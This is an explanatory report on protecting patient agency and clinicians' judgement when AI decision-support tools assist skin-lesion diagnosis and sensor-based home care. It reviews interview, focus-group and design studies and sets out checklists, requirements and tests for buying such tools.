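# Safeguards for patient agency and clinical judgement when AI supports diagnosis and home care

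## What needs protecting when AI supports care

Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered medical care mainly as decision-support software, which gives a clinician, carer or patient information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to a person. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, note that NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, and the World Health Organization both endorse tools that support a clinician over systems that replace one. But the person formally responsible for the final decision can have little influence over it in practice. Patients may lose their say in their own care, and clinicians may end up answering for choices that the software effectively made. Researchers, regulators and professional bodies have proposed a range of safeguards against both problems.

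This section uses two invented cases. In the first, a man of 58 shows his general practitioner (GP) a mole on his shoulder that has darkened over the summer. She photographs it, and within seconds an AI tool assesses it as probably benign and not needing a referral. She and the man must decide whether he should see a dermatologist anyway.

The other case is an 81-year-old woman with heart failure and early dementia who lives alone. A wristband, a bed sensor and a set of scales send data day and night to an AI tool, which alerts a community nurse when the pattern suggests she is getting worse. The nurse is usually in someone else's house when the alert arrives. The woman's paid carer and daughter get a message too.

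### The terms, as the two cases use them

Both pieces of software are *decision support tools*. The one in the GP's surgery is also a *recommending tool*, because it proposes an action. An *information-only tool* would only give the GP the probability of melanoma or mark the suspicious part of the photograph. Before the recommending tool could print "no referral needed", somebody other than the GP or the man with the mole had to choose the *decision threshold*, the probability of cancer above which a patient gets a referral.

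*Patient agency* is a patient's ability to understand, influence, question and refuse what happens in their care. In *I Choose to Live, for Life Itself*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 patients, health professionals and care workers in home care in Seoul, spent 60 hours observing, and concluded that agency depends heavily on whether the people around a patient recognise it. They dispute the usual account, which treats agency as something a person has or lacks. Staff often took physical dependence for an inability to choose, though a patient who needs help to wash may still know exactly where she wants to sleep.

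In *shared decision-making*, clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and what matters to the patient. The GP brings knowledge of moles, while the man knows that his brother died of melanoma and that he would gladly accept a scar to be certain. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, borrow three questions from the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help answer the first two, but even an accurate prediction doesn't settle the third, because the answer depends partly on the patient's values.

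*Responsibility* is the GP's duty to make the decision properly and to account for it. *Liability* is the legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation, and her employer can be liable as well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the GP thinks the mole looks ugly, reads "probably benign", then looks again and finds it less ugly. According to a law firm's briefing, AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the danger of automation bias greatest when time is short.

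### How a patient loses influence

A GP can unintentionally keep a patient from questioning an AI tool. If she reads the tool's result and tells a man that his mole seems harmless, but doesn't mention the AI, he has no reason to ask how often it misses a melanoma or whether its developers tested it on skin like his. Skin tone can matter in practice. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 studies, points to wound-assessment software that performed differently across skin tones. Telling him what part AI played in the assessment (*disclosure*) would not make the tool more accurate, but it would let him ask these questions.

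When an AI tool recommends a single course of action, the choice has already narrowed before doctor and patient talk. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe the standard arrangement in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. An algorithm uses electronic data to make a recommendation, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with her own decision. What the patient says can only influence which of the two she chooses. If the tool recommends "no referral" for a man's mole, the question becomes whether to overrule it. He and the doctor may never discuss taking a second photograph in six weeks, or removing the mole because he cannot stop worrying about it. The paper's alternative, sketched for diabetes, is a tool that predicts how each treatment would affect blood results or the risk of a heart attack, so that doctor and patient can start their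 conversation from those figures.

Funer and Wiesing (2024) also point out, in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, that an AI cannot take into account what nobody measured or recorded. In Seoul, Kim and colleagues found that doctors' and care workers' forms had little room for a patient's wishes; staff noted preferences and refusals briefly under "other" or left them out. One patient in their seventies, with diabetes and mild dementia, had developed a pressure ulcer from sitting on the floor all day with a dog. The doctor recommended a bed and cushions, but the patient wanted to stay on the floor with the dog and get something for the pain.

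No AI was involved in this case, but it is easy to see what a tool would recommend from the diagnoses and the wound alone. Kim and colleagues think software could also help by treating the patient's wish as fixed and suggesting, for example, a pressure-relieving floor mat. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

If the man objects anyway, he can argue with his GP but has no way to challenge the threshold. If the woman objects, she can take off her wristband, but somebody may record that she is uncooperative. Such labels stuck in the Seoul records, and a care worker admitted that once she hears a patient is difficult, even ordinary requests sound difficult. When a patient with depression took out a long rope to organise some clothes, a care worker who knew the history mistook this for a suicide attempt. Patients have very little influence within a service if they have to leave it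 to make an objection count. One patient on dialysis, who got medication changes and routine monitoring, decided that the service added nothing to their life and asked to stop it altogether.

### How a clinician keeps the responsibility and loses the means

The GP looks better placed because she can *override* the tool, that is, depart from its output. Funer and Wiesing argue that this freedom is real only if she has enough information to assess the output, enough competence to combine it with everything else she knows, and working conditions that leave her a choice.

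A clinician may think the edge of a mole looks irregular when an AI tool has labelled it "probably benign". The tool does not show which photographs its developers used, so she cannot know whether it does worse on patients like this one. Funer and Wiesing observe that someone who disagrees with an AI often has to produce more and better evidence than went into the AI's own statement, but she has only an impression, and other patients are waiting. Where staff and time are short, routine use of a tool can leave no time to review its output. If she also expects legal trouble for departing from the recommendation, it becomes what Funer and Wiesing call a "quasi-command", and she may sign off on it despite her doubts.

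Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink" because she draws blame away from everyone who designed, bought and installed the software. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes the same bind, in which a doctor may be accused of negligence for following a bad recommendation or for rejecting a good one. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has a stake in the argument, but legal scholars share at least part of the worry. *Accidental injustice* concludes that in England and Wales clinicians would probably be held solely negligent for harm from software defects.

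*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* lists several kinds of responsibility, including role responsibility and capacity responsibility. The GP's role makes her responsible for the decision whatever happens. But her capacity to make it well depends on her information and time, and other people control much of both.

The GP's judgement deserves protection because it serves her patients. Funer and Wiesing treat a doctor's autonomy as a means to the patient's good. They argue that she has no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, although she may, and sometimes must, depart from it when she has reasons in the individual case. Omeljančiuk and colleagues likewise regard an unexplained refusal to use a proven tool as a professional failure. The tool may well spot melanomas that the GP would miss, and if so, a safeguard that only made her trust herself more could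 lead to deaths. She needs to be able to tell whether the output fits this man.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, oversight is meaningful only if the clinician knows what the system is for and how it fails, can inspect the underlying clinical information, has the time and authority to reject the output, and can carry on safely when the system is down. A GP who has let the tool read every mole for five years may no longer read them well enough to work safely without it.

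### What changes at home

In the surgery, the clinician and patient are in the same room when the AI's output appears. The Seoul patients had a care worker for three to six hours a day but a health professional only once or twice a month. Wang and colleagues describe community nurses who often work alone, with little immediate specialist support, in homes whose physical and social conditions vary widely. So when the alert about the 81-year-old woman reaches her nurse, the nurse has a risk score and a telephone but cannot look at the woman's ankles or listen to her chest.

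The data also differ, because the man chose to show his mole, while the woman's sensors collect data whether or not she has anything to report. This is useful because visits give a poor picture. A care worker in the study by Kim and colleagues recalled a patient who complained of having no appetite but turned out to eat very well when alone. A kitchen sensor would have shown this within a day, but it would also have taken away the patient's choice of what to show a visitor.

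Relatives and paid carers act on what the tool sends, often before any nurse does. *Escalation* means passing an alert or a doubt to a person with the authority and skill to act on it, and at home this can fail at many points. One patient in Seoul kept having trouble eating. The care worker assumed age was the cause, and the patient collapsed from constipation. Doctors and nurses there shared a group chat, but not all the care workers belonged to it. An automatic alert solves this problem only if it reaches someone who knows what to do. A daughter who reads the alert while away from home may call an ambulance that her mother would have refused.

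The mother's capacity to decide may also fluctuate. Someone with early dementia can weigh a question well in the morning and poorly by evening, or become confused for a week during an infection. She may agree to the sensors in spring and not remember doing so in autumn. Carers can also underestimate a patient's capacity. Doctors in Seoul often spoke to the care worker instead of the patient, and some patients noticed and felt "invisible". Kim and colleagues recruited only people who could communicate and give informed consent, so their account leaves out many of the patients for whom these problems are hardest.

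### Four kinds of protection

The proposed safeguards fall into four kinds, based on who must act and when. The entries below are examples of each kind, not existing rules.

| Kind | Who acts | The man with the mole | The woman at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design requirement | Developer, and the buyer who insists on it | The tool displays its uncertainty and the groups on which its developers tested it | The woman can pause the sensors herself, and the nurse can see that she has |
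| Checklist | Clinician or manager, at a set moment | The GP confirms that the photograph is sharp and that the tool suits this patient | Before the sensors go in, the nurse confirms who gets alerts and what the woman has refused |
| Professional or legal duty | Clinician, employer or manufacturer | The GP must be able to justify the decision, whatever the tool advised | The care provider must name a qualified person who answers for the response to alerts |
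| Working procedure | The whole team | The GP writes down her own impression before she opens the AI result | The nurse phones the woman before anyone sends help, unless the alert signals an emergency |

Design requirements often begin as *user requirements*, which state what a tool must do or allow for the people it affects and are specific enough for someone to check. Wang and colleagues ask for clear thresholds for action and a way for nurses to question or override a recommendation. These are a good start, but an override button does little for a nurse who has no time to use it. Similarly, a checklist can remind nurses what to look for, but a tired team can tick the boxes without looking.

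Duties are the most binding safeguard but give clinicians the least practical help. The World Medical Association's code of ethics, which Funer and Wiesing quote, makes physicians responsible for their individual decisions and forbids them to compromise sound judgement to follow non-medical instructions, but it does not give them more time with each patient. Legal duties also vary with what the software does. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress has exempted some decision support software from US medical device law, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it would not cover the mole tool. Working procedures apply closest to the moment of decision, but they are the first safeguard that services drop when short of staff. A duty on the GP to judge for herself therefore makes sense only if a procedure gives her the time and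 the tool's design shows her the information she needs.

### What would count as evidence

The easiest way to study a safeguard is to ask people whether they approve of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. Hospitals should know this, but the figure doesn't measure whether endoscopists catch the AI's mistakes.

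A protection works if it leads to better decisions, improves understanding or reduces harm, compared with care without it. Counting overrides alone will mislead researchers, because a GP who rejects every output also rejects the correct ones. A useful test includes cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, and counts how often the GP rejects correct outputs or accepts wrong ones. To measure understanding, researchers can ask the man afterwards whether he knew that AI had assessed his mole and that he could object. Harm means melanomas found late, avoidable hospital admissions and, in the woman's case, unwanted intrusions. Some of these harms are rare or slow to appear, so a study needs many patients to detect a difference.

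Safeguards that seem obvious may not work. Omeljančiuk and colleagues report that having the AI show its reasons does not meaningfully reduce clinicians' tendency to accept its agreement uncritically.

Simulations can measure part of this. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* reports that the Shared CAIRE project ran 63 mock consultations between doctors and actors playing patients, using a simulated AI that the doctors believed was real. According to the white paper by Lawton and colleagues, the researchers also surveyed the actors on whether anyone had made them aware of the AI, and had other clinicians judge from the transcripts whether the decisions were appropriate. These methods measured understanding and decisions, but the project could not measure harm because it involved no real patients.

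The evidence for home care is thinner. Most of the 16 studies that Wang and colleagues found were at an early stage. Where studies reported outcomes for patients or services, the reviewers took them as signs that the tools were feasible and might be valuable, not as proof of lasting benefit. Those outcomes also concern only the AI tools themselves. Finding out whether the 81-year-old woman keeps more control of her care when she can pause her sensors would need a separate comparison.

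## Finding out what patients, clinicians and home carers require

The pause button on the 81-year-old woman's sensors is based on a guess about what she wants. She might prefer to keep the sensors running but stop her daughter from seeing the data, or want the bed sensor out of the house. To protect her say, a service has to ask her, or people like her, what they want before it sets up the tool, and then turn the answers into user requirements that someone can check.

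### Four ways of asking

Interviews suit busy staff, and subjects that people would rather not discuss in front of others. How much people say depends on the time available and on who is asking. Uihlein, Beissel and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff*, interviewed 15 staff at a German university hospital about a planned AI tool for older surgical patients, and the average interview lasted less than 14 minutes. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 professionals in the English West Midlands for an average of 37 minutes each. The participants knew their interviewer was a GP, so they may have spoken more freely to her about workload and less freely about GPs who don't listen. An interview also records only what someone expects to do, and a doctor who says she would always double-check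 the tool may not do so when the waiting room is full.

A focus group brings several people together so they can react to each other's views. It can reveal experiences patients share, but a confident speaker can steer the discussion, and people may not mention worries that embarrass them.

Few patients or clinicians have knowingly used a medical AI tool, so researchers often give them a *case vignette*, a short invented case, to react to. After the first few interviews, Cooper and colleagues moved their vignette earlier in the interview, because most participants had never used AI in health care and a concrete patient helped them think about it. But people tend to discuss whatever the case contains, so if nobody in the vignette refuses the tool, the group may never discuss refusal.

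Prototypes, early versions that people can handle, uncover problems that people wouldn't think to mention in an interview. *An Accessible Multifunctional System to Support Safe and Independent Aging in Place* (Aldenhoven, 2025) reports that older people who were shown a monitoring app struggled with labels as ordinary as "care team". But a laboratory session can't show what it is like to live with the app's alerts for six months.

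### What patients told the DESIREE project

DESIREE was a German research project on decision support in kidney medicine, surgery and nursing. The federal research ministry funded it from March 2020 to August 2023, according to *DEcision Support In Routine and Emergency HEalth Care*, the project page of Fraunhofer ISI, a partner institute. *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues, 2025) reports what patients thought, based on three focus groups held by video call between April 2021 and April 2022. The groups lasted about two hours each and included 18 patients aged 24 to 76. Other parts of the project dealt with future doctors and nurses and with software designers.

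Each of the three groups discussed one vignette. Five kidney patients considered an app that forecasts the course of chronic kidney disease and helps the doctor plan treatment. Six surgical patients considered a system, similar to the da Vinci operating robot, that guides the surgeon and recommends where to cut. Seven people from home ventilation care considered a "Safety Box" that gives carers and relatives instructions for looking after a ventilated patient, including in an emergency. The real Safety Box has no AI, so the researchers added it for the vignette.

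The patients based their trust in doctors on the doctors' training and experience and on their own gut feeling. They judged software in much the same way, by its results, and assumed that a doctor who offers a tool has learned to use it and believes it works. If the doctor uses the tool only because the hospital bought it, the patient's trust is unfounded.

Participants had more difficulty when they imagined the doctor and the AI disagreeing. One kidney patient said they "would be totally confused as a patient" and would not know which to trust. Another person in the same group expected to lose trust in both. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to how patients see the software's role. Patients who see it as the doctor's instrument trust it as far as they trust the doctor, and the two can still decide together. Patients who see it as a second opinion have to choose between two experts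 at every disagreement, without the knowledge to do so. It would be better to require doctors to explain why they depart from the AI's output, since hiding the disagreement would only keep patients from questioning the outcome.

The patients mostly wanted one person, the surgeon "holding the knife", to answer for the decision, because they can talk to a surgeon but expected to have no contact with a manufacturer and to carry the burden of proof against it. One participant wanted the law to settle in advance that the surgeon alone is responsible, so that patients need not pursue the producer for damages. Lawton and colleagues criticise a similar arrangement for turning clinicians into liability sinks. But the patients' underlying wish was for someone they could reach who would deal with the problem, and a hospital could provide that without holding the surgeon liable for a software fault.

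Self-determination mattered most to the home ventilation group. They feared that carers would ventilate them by a standard scheme and stop talking to them. One participant claimed a right to "medical irrationality", meaning that a patient may want something the device rates as wrong. Another insisted that carers must respect it when people who can no longer speak wave away the mask. One kidney patient did not want to hear that they might develop diabetes in five or ten years. Others in that group would have liked to enter their own measurements, so that the app did not rely only on information from the doctor.

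Schneider and colleagues conclude that patients and professionals both need better information about what these tools do. *Unterstützung ärztlicher und pflegerischer Tätigkeit durch KI* ("Supporting medical and nursing activities with AI"; Bratan, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's wider recommendations, which cover development, clinical use, information and consent, training, and research alongside the tools' introduction. They address every group involved, from developers to nurses, but they are only recommendations, meant to supplement existing guidance. In the patient study behind them, 18 patients discussed imagined tools. None had encountered such a system in their own care, and the last discussion took place before chatbots made AI familiar to most people.

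### What professionals require

Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, asked 24 professionals who care for older people in the Netherlands similar questions. Thirteen were nurses, and the others were care coordinators, data specialists and staff of the centres that answer alarms. Each considered two imaginary dashboards fed by sensors in a client's home. The simpler one gathered the readings in one place and coloured them red, orange or green. The other also predicted events such as falls and recommended what to do. The interviewers then went through six principles for responsible AI from the World Health Organization, partly because several participants had little practice thinking about the risks.

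From the answers, Lukkien and colleagues drew seven prerequisites.

| Prerequisite | What participants had in mind |
|---|---|
| Regular discussion of data collection | Collect only what serves a goal the client has agreed to, such as finding out what goes wrong with the ten o'clock medication, and revisit the choice as needs change |
| Software that is proactive, within limits | The tool points out a concern, and the carers work out what to do about it |
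| Small steps | Start with simple functions and add predictions and advice as trust and experience grow |
| Customisation | Clients differ in which sensors they accept and who may see the data. A carer with little medical training needs the prompt "discuss this with the nurse", which would irritate a nurse |
| Measures against bias and narrow views | The tool shows which data led to its output and offers several options, and staff learn to question it |
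| Learning from carers | Carers can set alert thresholds for a particular client, correct the tool and record that a client refuses physiotherapy, so that it stops recommending it |
| Routine use | Staff consult the tool as a normal part of their work, but may depart from it if they have thought about it |

Some of these prerequisites are much readier for use than others. A buyer can check within minutes whether a nurse can set a threshold for one client, but a developer can't build "small steps that match trust" until someone specifies what level of trust permits which function. Sixteen of the 24 participants had a formal role in bringing digital technology into their organisation, which gave them a reason to see the tools favourably. Lukkien and colleagues did not interview any clients, although the first prerequisite gives clients a part in deciding about data.

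One nurse's example shows why the professionals wanted to be able to disagree with the software. A client with severe autism often retreats to his room and feels well there. The software might flag a risk of loneliness because he spends so much time there. A carer who acted on that warning would overstimulate him.

Cooper and colleagues asked GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about patients with several long-term conditions, for whom guidelines on single diseases often conflict. In their vignette, Janet has just been diagnosed with depression, and she and her GP worry about how an antidepressant would interact with her other medicines. Participants first explained how they would normally choose a treatment, then how they would use an AI tool that compared the options.

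Sixteen of the 20 insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision. The same number required a simple tool that works with their existing records, and several said they wouldn't use it otherwise. Eleven wanted outputs that patients could understand too. Nine would have more confidence if the tool gave reasons for its suggestions, especially unfamiliar ones. One GP wanted to see the trade-off itself so that he could discuss it with Janet, for instance the risk of bleeding on one antidepressant against the weight gain and higher blood pressure that another might cause.

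These numbers show how many people brought up a subject in a loosely structured conversation, not how many held a view. Only three raised their legal position if they ignored the AI, but the other 17 might well have expressed the same worry if asked. Eleven participants would be comfortable trusting the tool when it suggested something familiar, and one GP said he wouldn't double-check because checking would defeat the purpose. Designers should therefore be cautious about explanations that clinicians have to click on, which would probably go unread when the tool and the clinician make the same mistake.

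### What happened when the answers reached the designers

LifeTomorrow, the app that Aldenhoven studied, combines a smartwatch, a tablet and sensors for carbon monoxide and the stove. It shows readings and sends alerts about falls and other dangers, but does not recommend care. The older person decides which data a relative sees and can withdraw access at any time.

In the first round, four older people, eight family caregivers and seven designers viewed pictures of the screens over video. In the second, nine older people, six caregivers and three designers tried a working version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Aldenhoven counts 37 participants, but five took part in both rounds, so there were 32 different people.

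Between the rounds, the developers renamed "care team" to "community" and "hashtags" to "group chats". They also replaced unclear icons, added explanations to buttons, and gave caregivers local groups and notifications about critical readings. Older people then quickly completed tasks such as finding the week's highest heart rate. This is reasonable evidence that the second version was easier to use. It is weaker evidence about safety or control in home care, because all the older participants were in good health and could travel to the laboratory on their own, and nobody used the app in daily life.

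In Augsburg, the OCTOLAB project is developing an AI that examines scans of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and helps to set the laser that treats it. To bring citizens' views into the work, Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues (2026, *Enhancing trust and agency*) held one focus group of about two hours with 13 people who had responded to posters and flyers. After an introduction to AI and the prototype, the group discussed three scenarios: a doctor using the device, a trained nurse using it, and people buying it for use at home.

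Many of the citizens were not very concerned about the AI's inner workings, and one pointed out that doctors are black boxes too. They wanted honest information from the doctor, including which data the developers had used to train the AI, and the option to refuse AI without any disadvantage. They worried that a doctor under time pressure would follow the output blindly. They accepted AI far more readily for diagnosis than for treatment.

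Ziethmann and colleagues report four changes. The developers decided to add heatmaps, which mark the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI, and they provided confidence scores with its predictions. The medical team included automation bias in doctors' training. The developers also chose active learning, in which the AI selects images for a doctor to label, so that it keeps learning from experts.

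The team also discussed an on-screen warning that the AI may perform worse on darker skin, separate models for different skin types, and training on several hospitals' data without pooling it, but did not report adopting any of them. It has not yet decided how to address the doubts about AI in treatment, and the changes do not include a way to opt out.

The changes therefore only loosely matched the requests. The citizens asked mainly for honest conversation, facts about the training data and a right to refuse, but the most visible changes were heatmaps and scores. A heatmap could show the man with the mole that the AI had reacted to the dark edge, but not whether it had been trained on images of skin like his. Ziethmann and colleagues cite research in which such displays sometimes distorted doctors' reasoning, and they have not reported a test of whether theirs help patients to understand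 or question a diagnosis. OCTOLAB shows that a focus group can change a design, but it is still unknown whether the changes improved it.

### Where the groups want different things

Aldenhoven found that older participants valued sharing selected data, while family caregivers often favoured constant surveillance. One caregiver expected to look at the shared readings first thing every day. An older participant said of the app, "It's surveilling me", but accepted it because they had chosen it and controlled who saw the data. LifeTomorrow leaves the decision about sharing to the older person, which seems right for people who are healthy and know what they want. The decision is harder for the woman with early dementia, who might switch off sharing on a bad evening and forget that she had done so. She and her daughter could agree in advance what should happen then. The designers in the study also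 made the useful suggestion of showing older people exactly what their relatives see.

The citizens in Augsburg wanted to know about the AI before the consultation. The surgical staff whom Uihlein and colleagues interviewed were divided, with four statements in favour of informing patients and three in favour of using the tool without informing them. These statements are too few to show what surgical staff in general prefer, but a hospital can't assume that staff will tell patients unprompted.

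Workload divides people less obviously. The Dutch nurses hoped that software would take over the tedious analysis of sensor data, but they feared a flood of alerts and pressure to act on each one. One asked whether they would still have the right to say "I see it differently". A data specialist in the same study wanted to organise the work so that carers "cannot work around" the algorithm. In that organisation, carers still decide, but the coordinating practitioner and the manager must discuss every client whom the algorithm flags, so each flag adds work.

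In Uihlein and colleagues' interviews, both nursing managers and doctors said that short staffing can harm care, so the disagreement is not simply between nurses and managers. It is about who may require others to respond to an alert, and who gets any time that the tool saves. Eight of Cooper and colleagues' 20 participants expected time savings. Ziethmann and colleagues, like their focus group, suspected that clinics would use that time to see more patients. A requirement can address this openly, for example by stating how many alerts one nurse may receive in a shift and what happens to the rest.

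### From a remark to a test

The participant who spoke of medical irrationality gave the example of a device alert that a patient is getting far too much air, when the patient knows this and wants it because it makes speaking easier. The carer then has to decide whether to act on the alert or follow the patient's wishes. Another group member objected to a future in which "the machine says" how things have to be.

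Developers can't test a requirement as general as "the machine should not decide", although most people would agree with it. The first step is to identify which decision it refers to. One possibility is where to set the alert limit, the reading at which the software calls a carer. If the software tightens this limit by itself, the carer will hear repeated alarms about air that the patient has chosen, and will probably turn the alarm down.

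Next comes the question of who may change the limit. Some of Lukkien and colleagues' participants wanted carers to set thresholds for individual clients. The DESIREE patients wanted their own will to count. A requirement has to choose, and one version might read as follows:

> The software may suggest a new alert limit but must never apply it. The limit changes only after the patient agrees and the clinician responsible for the ventilation confirms the change. Every alert shows the patient's reason for the current limit.

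DESIREE did not publish this rule or the test below, but a buyer could run the test on a spare device before any patient uses it:

1. Feed the software readings that lead it to suggest a tighter limit, and leave the suggestion unanswered for 24 hours. The old limit must still apply.
2. Log in as a carer and try to change the limit. The software must refuse.
3. Log in as the responsible clinician and try to change it without recording the patient's agreement. The software must refuse again.
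4. Record the agreement and confirm the change. The new limit must take effect, and the log must show who agreed, who confirmed and when.
5. Trigger an alert. The patient's reason, "I speak better with more air", must appear on the carer's screen.

The tool fails if any step fails.

The written rule must settle questions that the remark left open. A patient with pneumonia may need a tighter limit overnight but be too ill to answer, so the rule needs an emergency exception that expires after some hours. It must also specify who can agree on behalf of a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. The rule gives the clinician a veto, which leaves the patient with less control than the participant asked for. A service could let the patient's choice stand unless it endangers someone else, but that is a moral and legal decision that a software developer should not make alone.

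The test also cannot establish whether the clinician asked the patient, only that she ticked a box marked "patient agrees". To find out, the service could visit patients a month later and ask whether they know their alert limit and remember agreeing to it. It should also take the draft back to the people who made the original remarks, because they may say that the alert limit was never what bothered them.

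### How far patients take part

*Participatory design* means that the people who will use or live with a technology help to shape it, instead of only commenting on the result. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of AI decision support that involved clinical staff. Doctors took part in nearly all of them, nurses in many, and other professions only occasionally. Only eight studies described their work as co-design, co-creation or participatory design.

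Staff mostly helped define needs, fit the tool to the working day and design its explanations. In several projects they also influenced the choice or labelling of data. Lack of time and limited continuity were common obstacles. Fairness and bias rarely came up.

The review by Rambach and colleagues does not measure how far patients take part, because it included only studies that involved clinical staff. Even among these, many projects did not include nurses or therapists. Patients were probably not included more often, though this is an inference. Rambach and colleagues also warn of tokenism, where people formally take part but have little influence, and of developers who collect feedback to justify a design they have already chosen.

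By that standard, these projects gave patients and the public modest influence. In DESIREE, researchers drew the conclusions from the views patients supplied. In OCTOLAB, the citizens met once, and medical and technical experts then discussed what to do about the citizens' concerns. Cooper and colleagues interviewed only professionals, but eight patient and public advisers helped write the interview guide and interpret the results. In LifeTomorrow, people could react to a second version, although only five of them had seen the first.

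Researchers can involve participants for longer. For *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) held eight workshop sessions over four months with nine older adults and family caregivers. The participants started from their own experience of care, then imagined future voice assistants, and finally considered which values would affect whether they accepted one. Repeated sessions give people time to change their minds, but they also require more effort from participants, which may be why there were only nine.

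### Can so few volunteers speak for everyone?

A sceptic could say that these findings are not a basis for requirements, because 18 patients, 13 citizens and 32 people involved with an app cannot represent the millions whom such tools may affect. The participants were also unusual. DESIREE recruited through self-help groups, whose members tend to take more interest in their care than other patients. The OCTOLAB participants responded to a poster, and all of them were white. Schneider and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both stopped recruiting when they judged that more participants would add nothing new, but that judgement applies only to the kind of people who had volunteered.

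The objection is correct that these studies can't show that most patients want to know about AI or that most relatives want constant monitoring. But many requirements don't depend on how many people share a need. One ventilated patient who needs extra air to speak is enough to show that a fixed alert limit would harm somebody, and letting people adjust the limit has little downside for the others. Small studies are good at finding such cases, which a larger survey with ready-made questions could easily miss.

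Small, narrow samples are a poor basis for choices in which one group gains and another loses. One such choice is whether relatives can see an older person's data unless she objects, or only if she agrees. That default will affect thousands of families who never change the setting. Another is the number of alerts per shift, which determines how many real emergencies nurses miss and how many false alarms they chase. For such choices, a service needs larger and more varied samples, and then a trial.

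Asking more people won't uncover every need. Of the 20 professionals in Cooper and colleagues' study, only one was specifically worried that biased training data would worsen inequalities, and some of the others thought AI might counteract human bias. If requirements were chosen by how many people raised them, testing the tool on different groups of patients would be left out. It should be required because of evidence about how such tools perform, whether or not a focus group mentions it.

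The people who are hardest to recruit are often those with the most to lose. DESIREE required participants who could consent, spoke sufficient German and felt well enough for a video call, and LifeTomorrow needed people who could get to a laboratory. The 81-year-old woman might not have qualified for either. If she agrees, a service could instead try the equipment with her for a few weeks. The nurse could ask her about it on good days and watch what she does on other days. If she keeps taking off the wristband at bedtime, the nurse should record that as feedback on the equipment.

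## Choosing a tool and deciding what it may do

Requirements protect patients only if someone checks real products against them. The buyer has to find out whether a tool suits the service's own patients, and then decide how much of each decision to leave to it. A practice can choose an accurate tool for assessing moles but make the mistake of letting it decide alone who sees a dermatologist.

### Who fills in the checklist and who reviews it

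One way to organise the check is to use the *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which started in the United States in 2022. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* reports that CHAI has over 150 member organisations, including Mayo Clinic, Stanford Medicine, Google and Microsoft, with the FDA and other federal agencies as observers. CHAI chose the checklist items largely by surveying its own community and keeping those that at least half of the respondents rated extremely important. Companies that sell health AI could therefore influence the questions buyers ask them.

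A *Reporter* collects evidence from people who know the tool, such as data scientists, clinicians and lawyers, and enters a short answer to each question with a reference to the supporting document. A *Reviewer* then notes gaps in the answers and writes a summary to help managers decide whether to go ahead. The Reviewer can be an executive of the hospital or the developer. CHAI considers an additional outside review ideal but does not require it. In its example of a hospital buying software that helps read mammograms, the chief medical officer is the hospital's Reporter, the developer names its own Reporters, and the procurement team may pick the Reviewer.

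The teams repeat the exercise at four checkpoints: during planning, before a small pilot, before full deployment, and periodically afterwards. The planning checkpoint alone has 79 numbered questions. A GP practice with three doctors has no data engineer to answer them. CHAI suggests that small clinics consult outside experts or look for vendors who are open about how they developed the tool. The American College of Cardiology's *AI in Health Care* is a shorter list of eight steps, including a trial with a small group of users.

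A small service could also focus on five questions: what the tool is for, whether anyone has tested it on similar patients, how it fails, what a failure would do to a patient, and who can stop it. This order makes sense because the service doesn't need to study how a tool fails if nobody designed it for the job.

### What the tool is for, and for whom it works

The Coalition for Health AI wants buyers to document the tool's purpose, its intended users and its place in the patient's care, and to show that it clearly improves on what they do now. Suppose the developer built the mole tool to help dermatologists decide which of their referred patients to see first. A GP deciding whether to refer a patient at all would be using it for a different purpose. Sometimes the service needs no AI. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial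 Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* that a structured form or a nurse-led protocol may be safer or more practical.

CHAI's questions about validation cover whether the developer trained or tested the tool in a setting like the buyer's, and whether differences in patients, staff, treatment or workload could distort its results. Buyers should also find out whether the vendor will share results for different groups of patients and allow an outside organisation to test for bias.

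CHAI illustrates the procedure with an asthma tool. In the sample answer, outcomes are similar for all groups except Black patients, who have more emergency admissions at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks this criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. This is the right follow-up because a tool can perform very well on average and still fail one group.

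### The same tool among healthier patients

A tool can be as accurate as advertised and still mislead people who use it in a new setting. For example, a hypothetical tool has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a *specificity* of 90%, so it clears 90 of every 100 who don't. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease, and 1,000 in general practice, where 2% do.

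| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |
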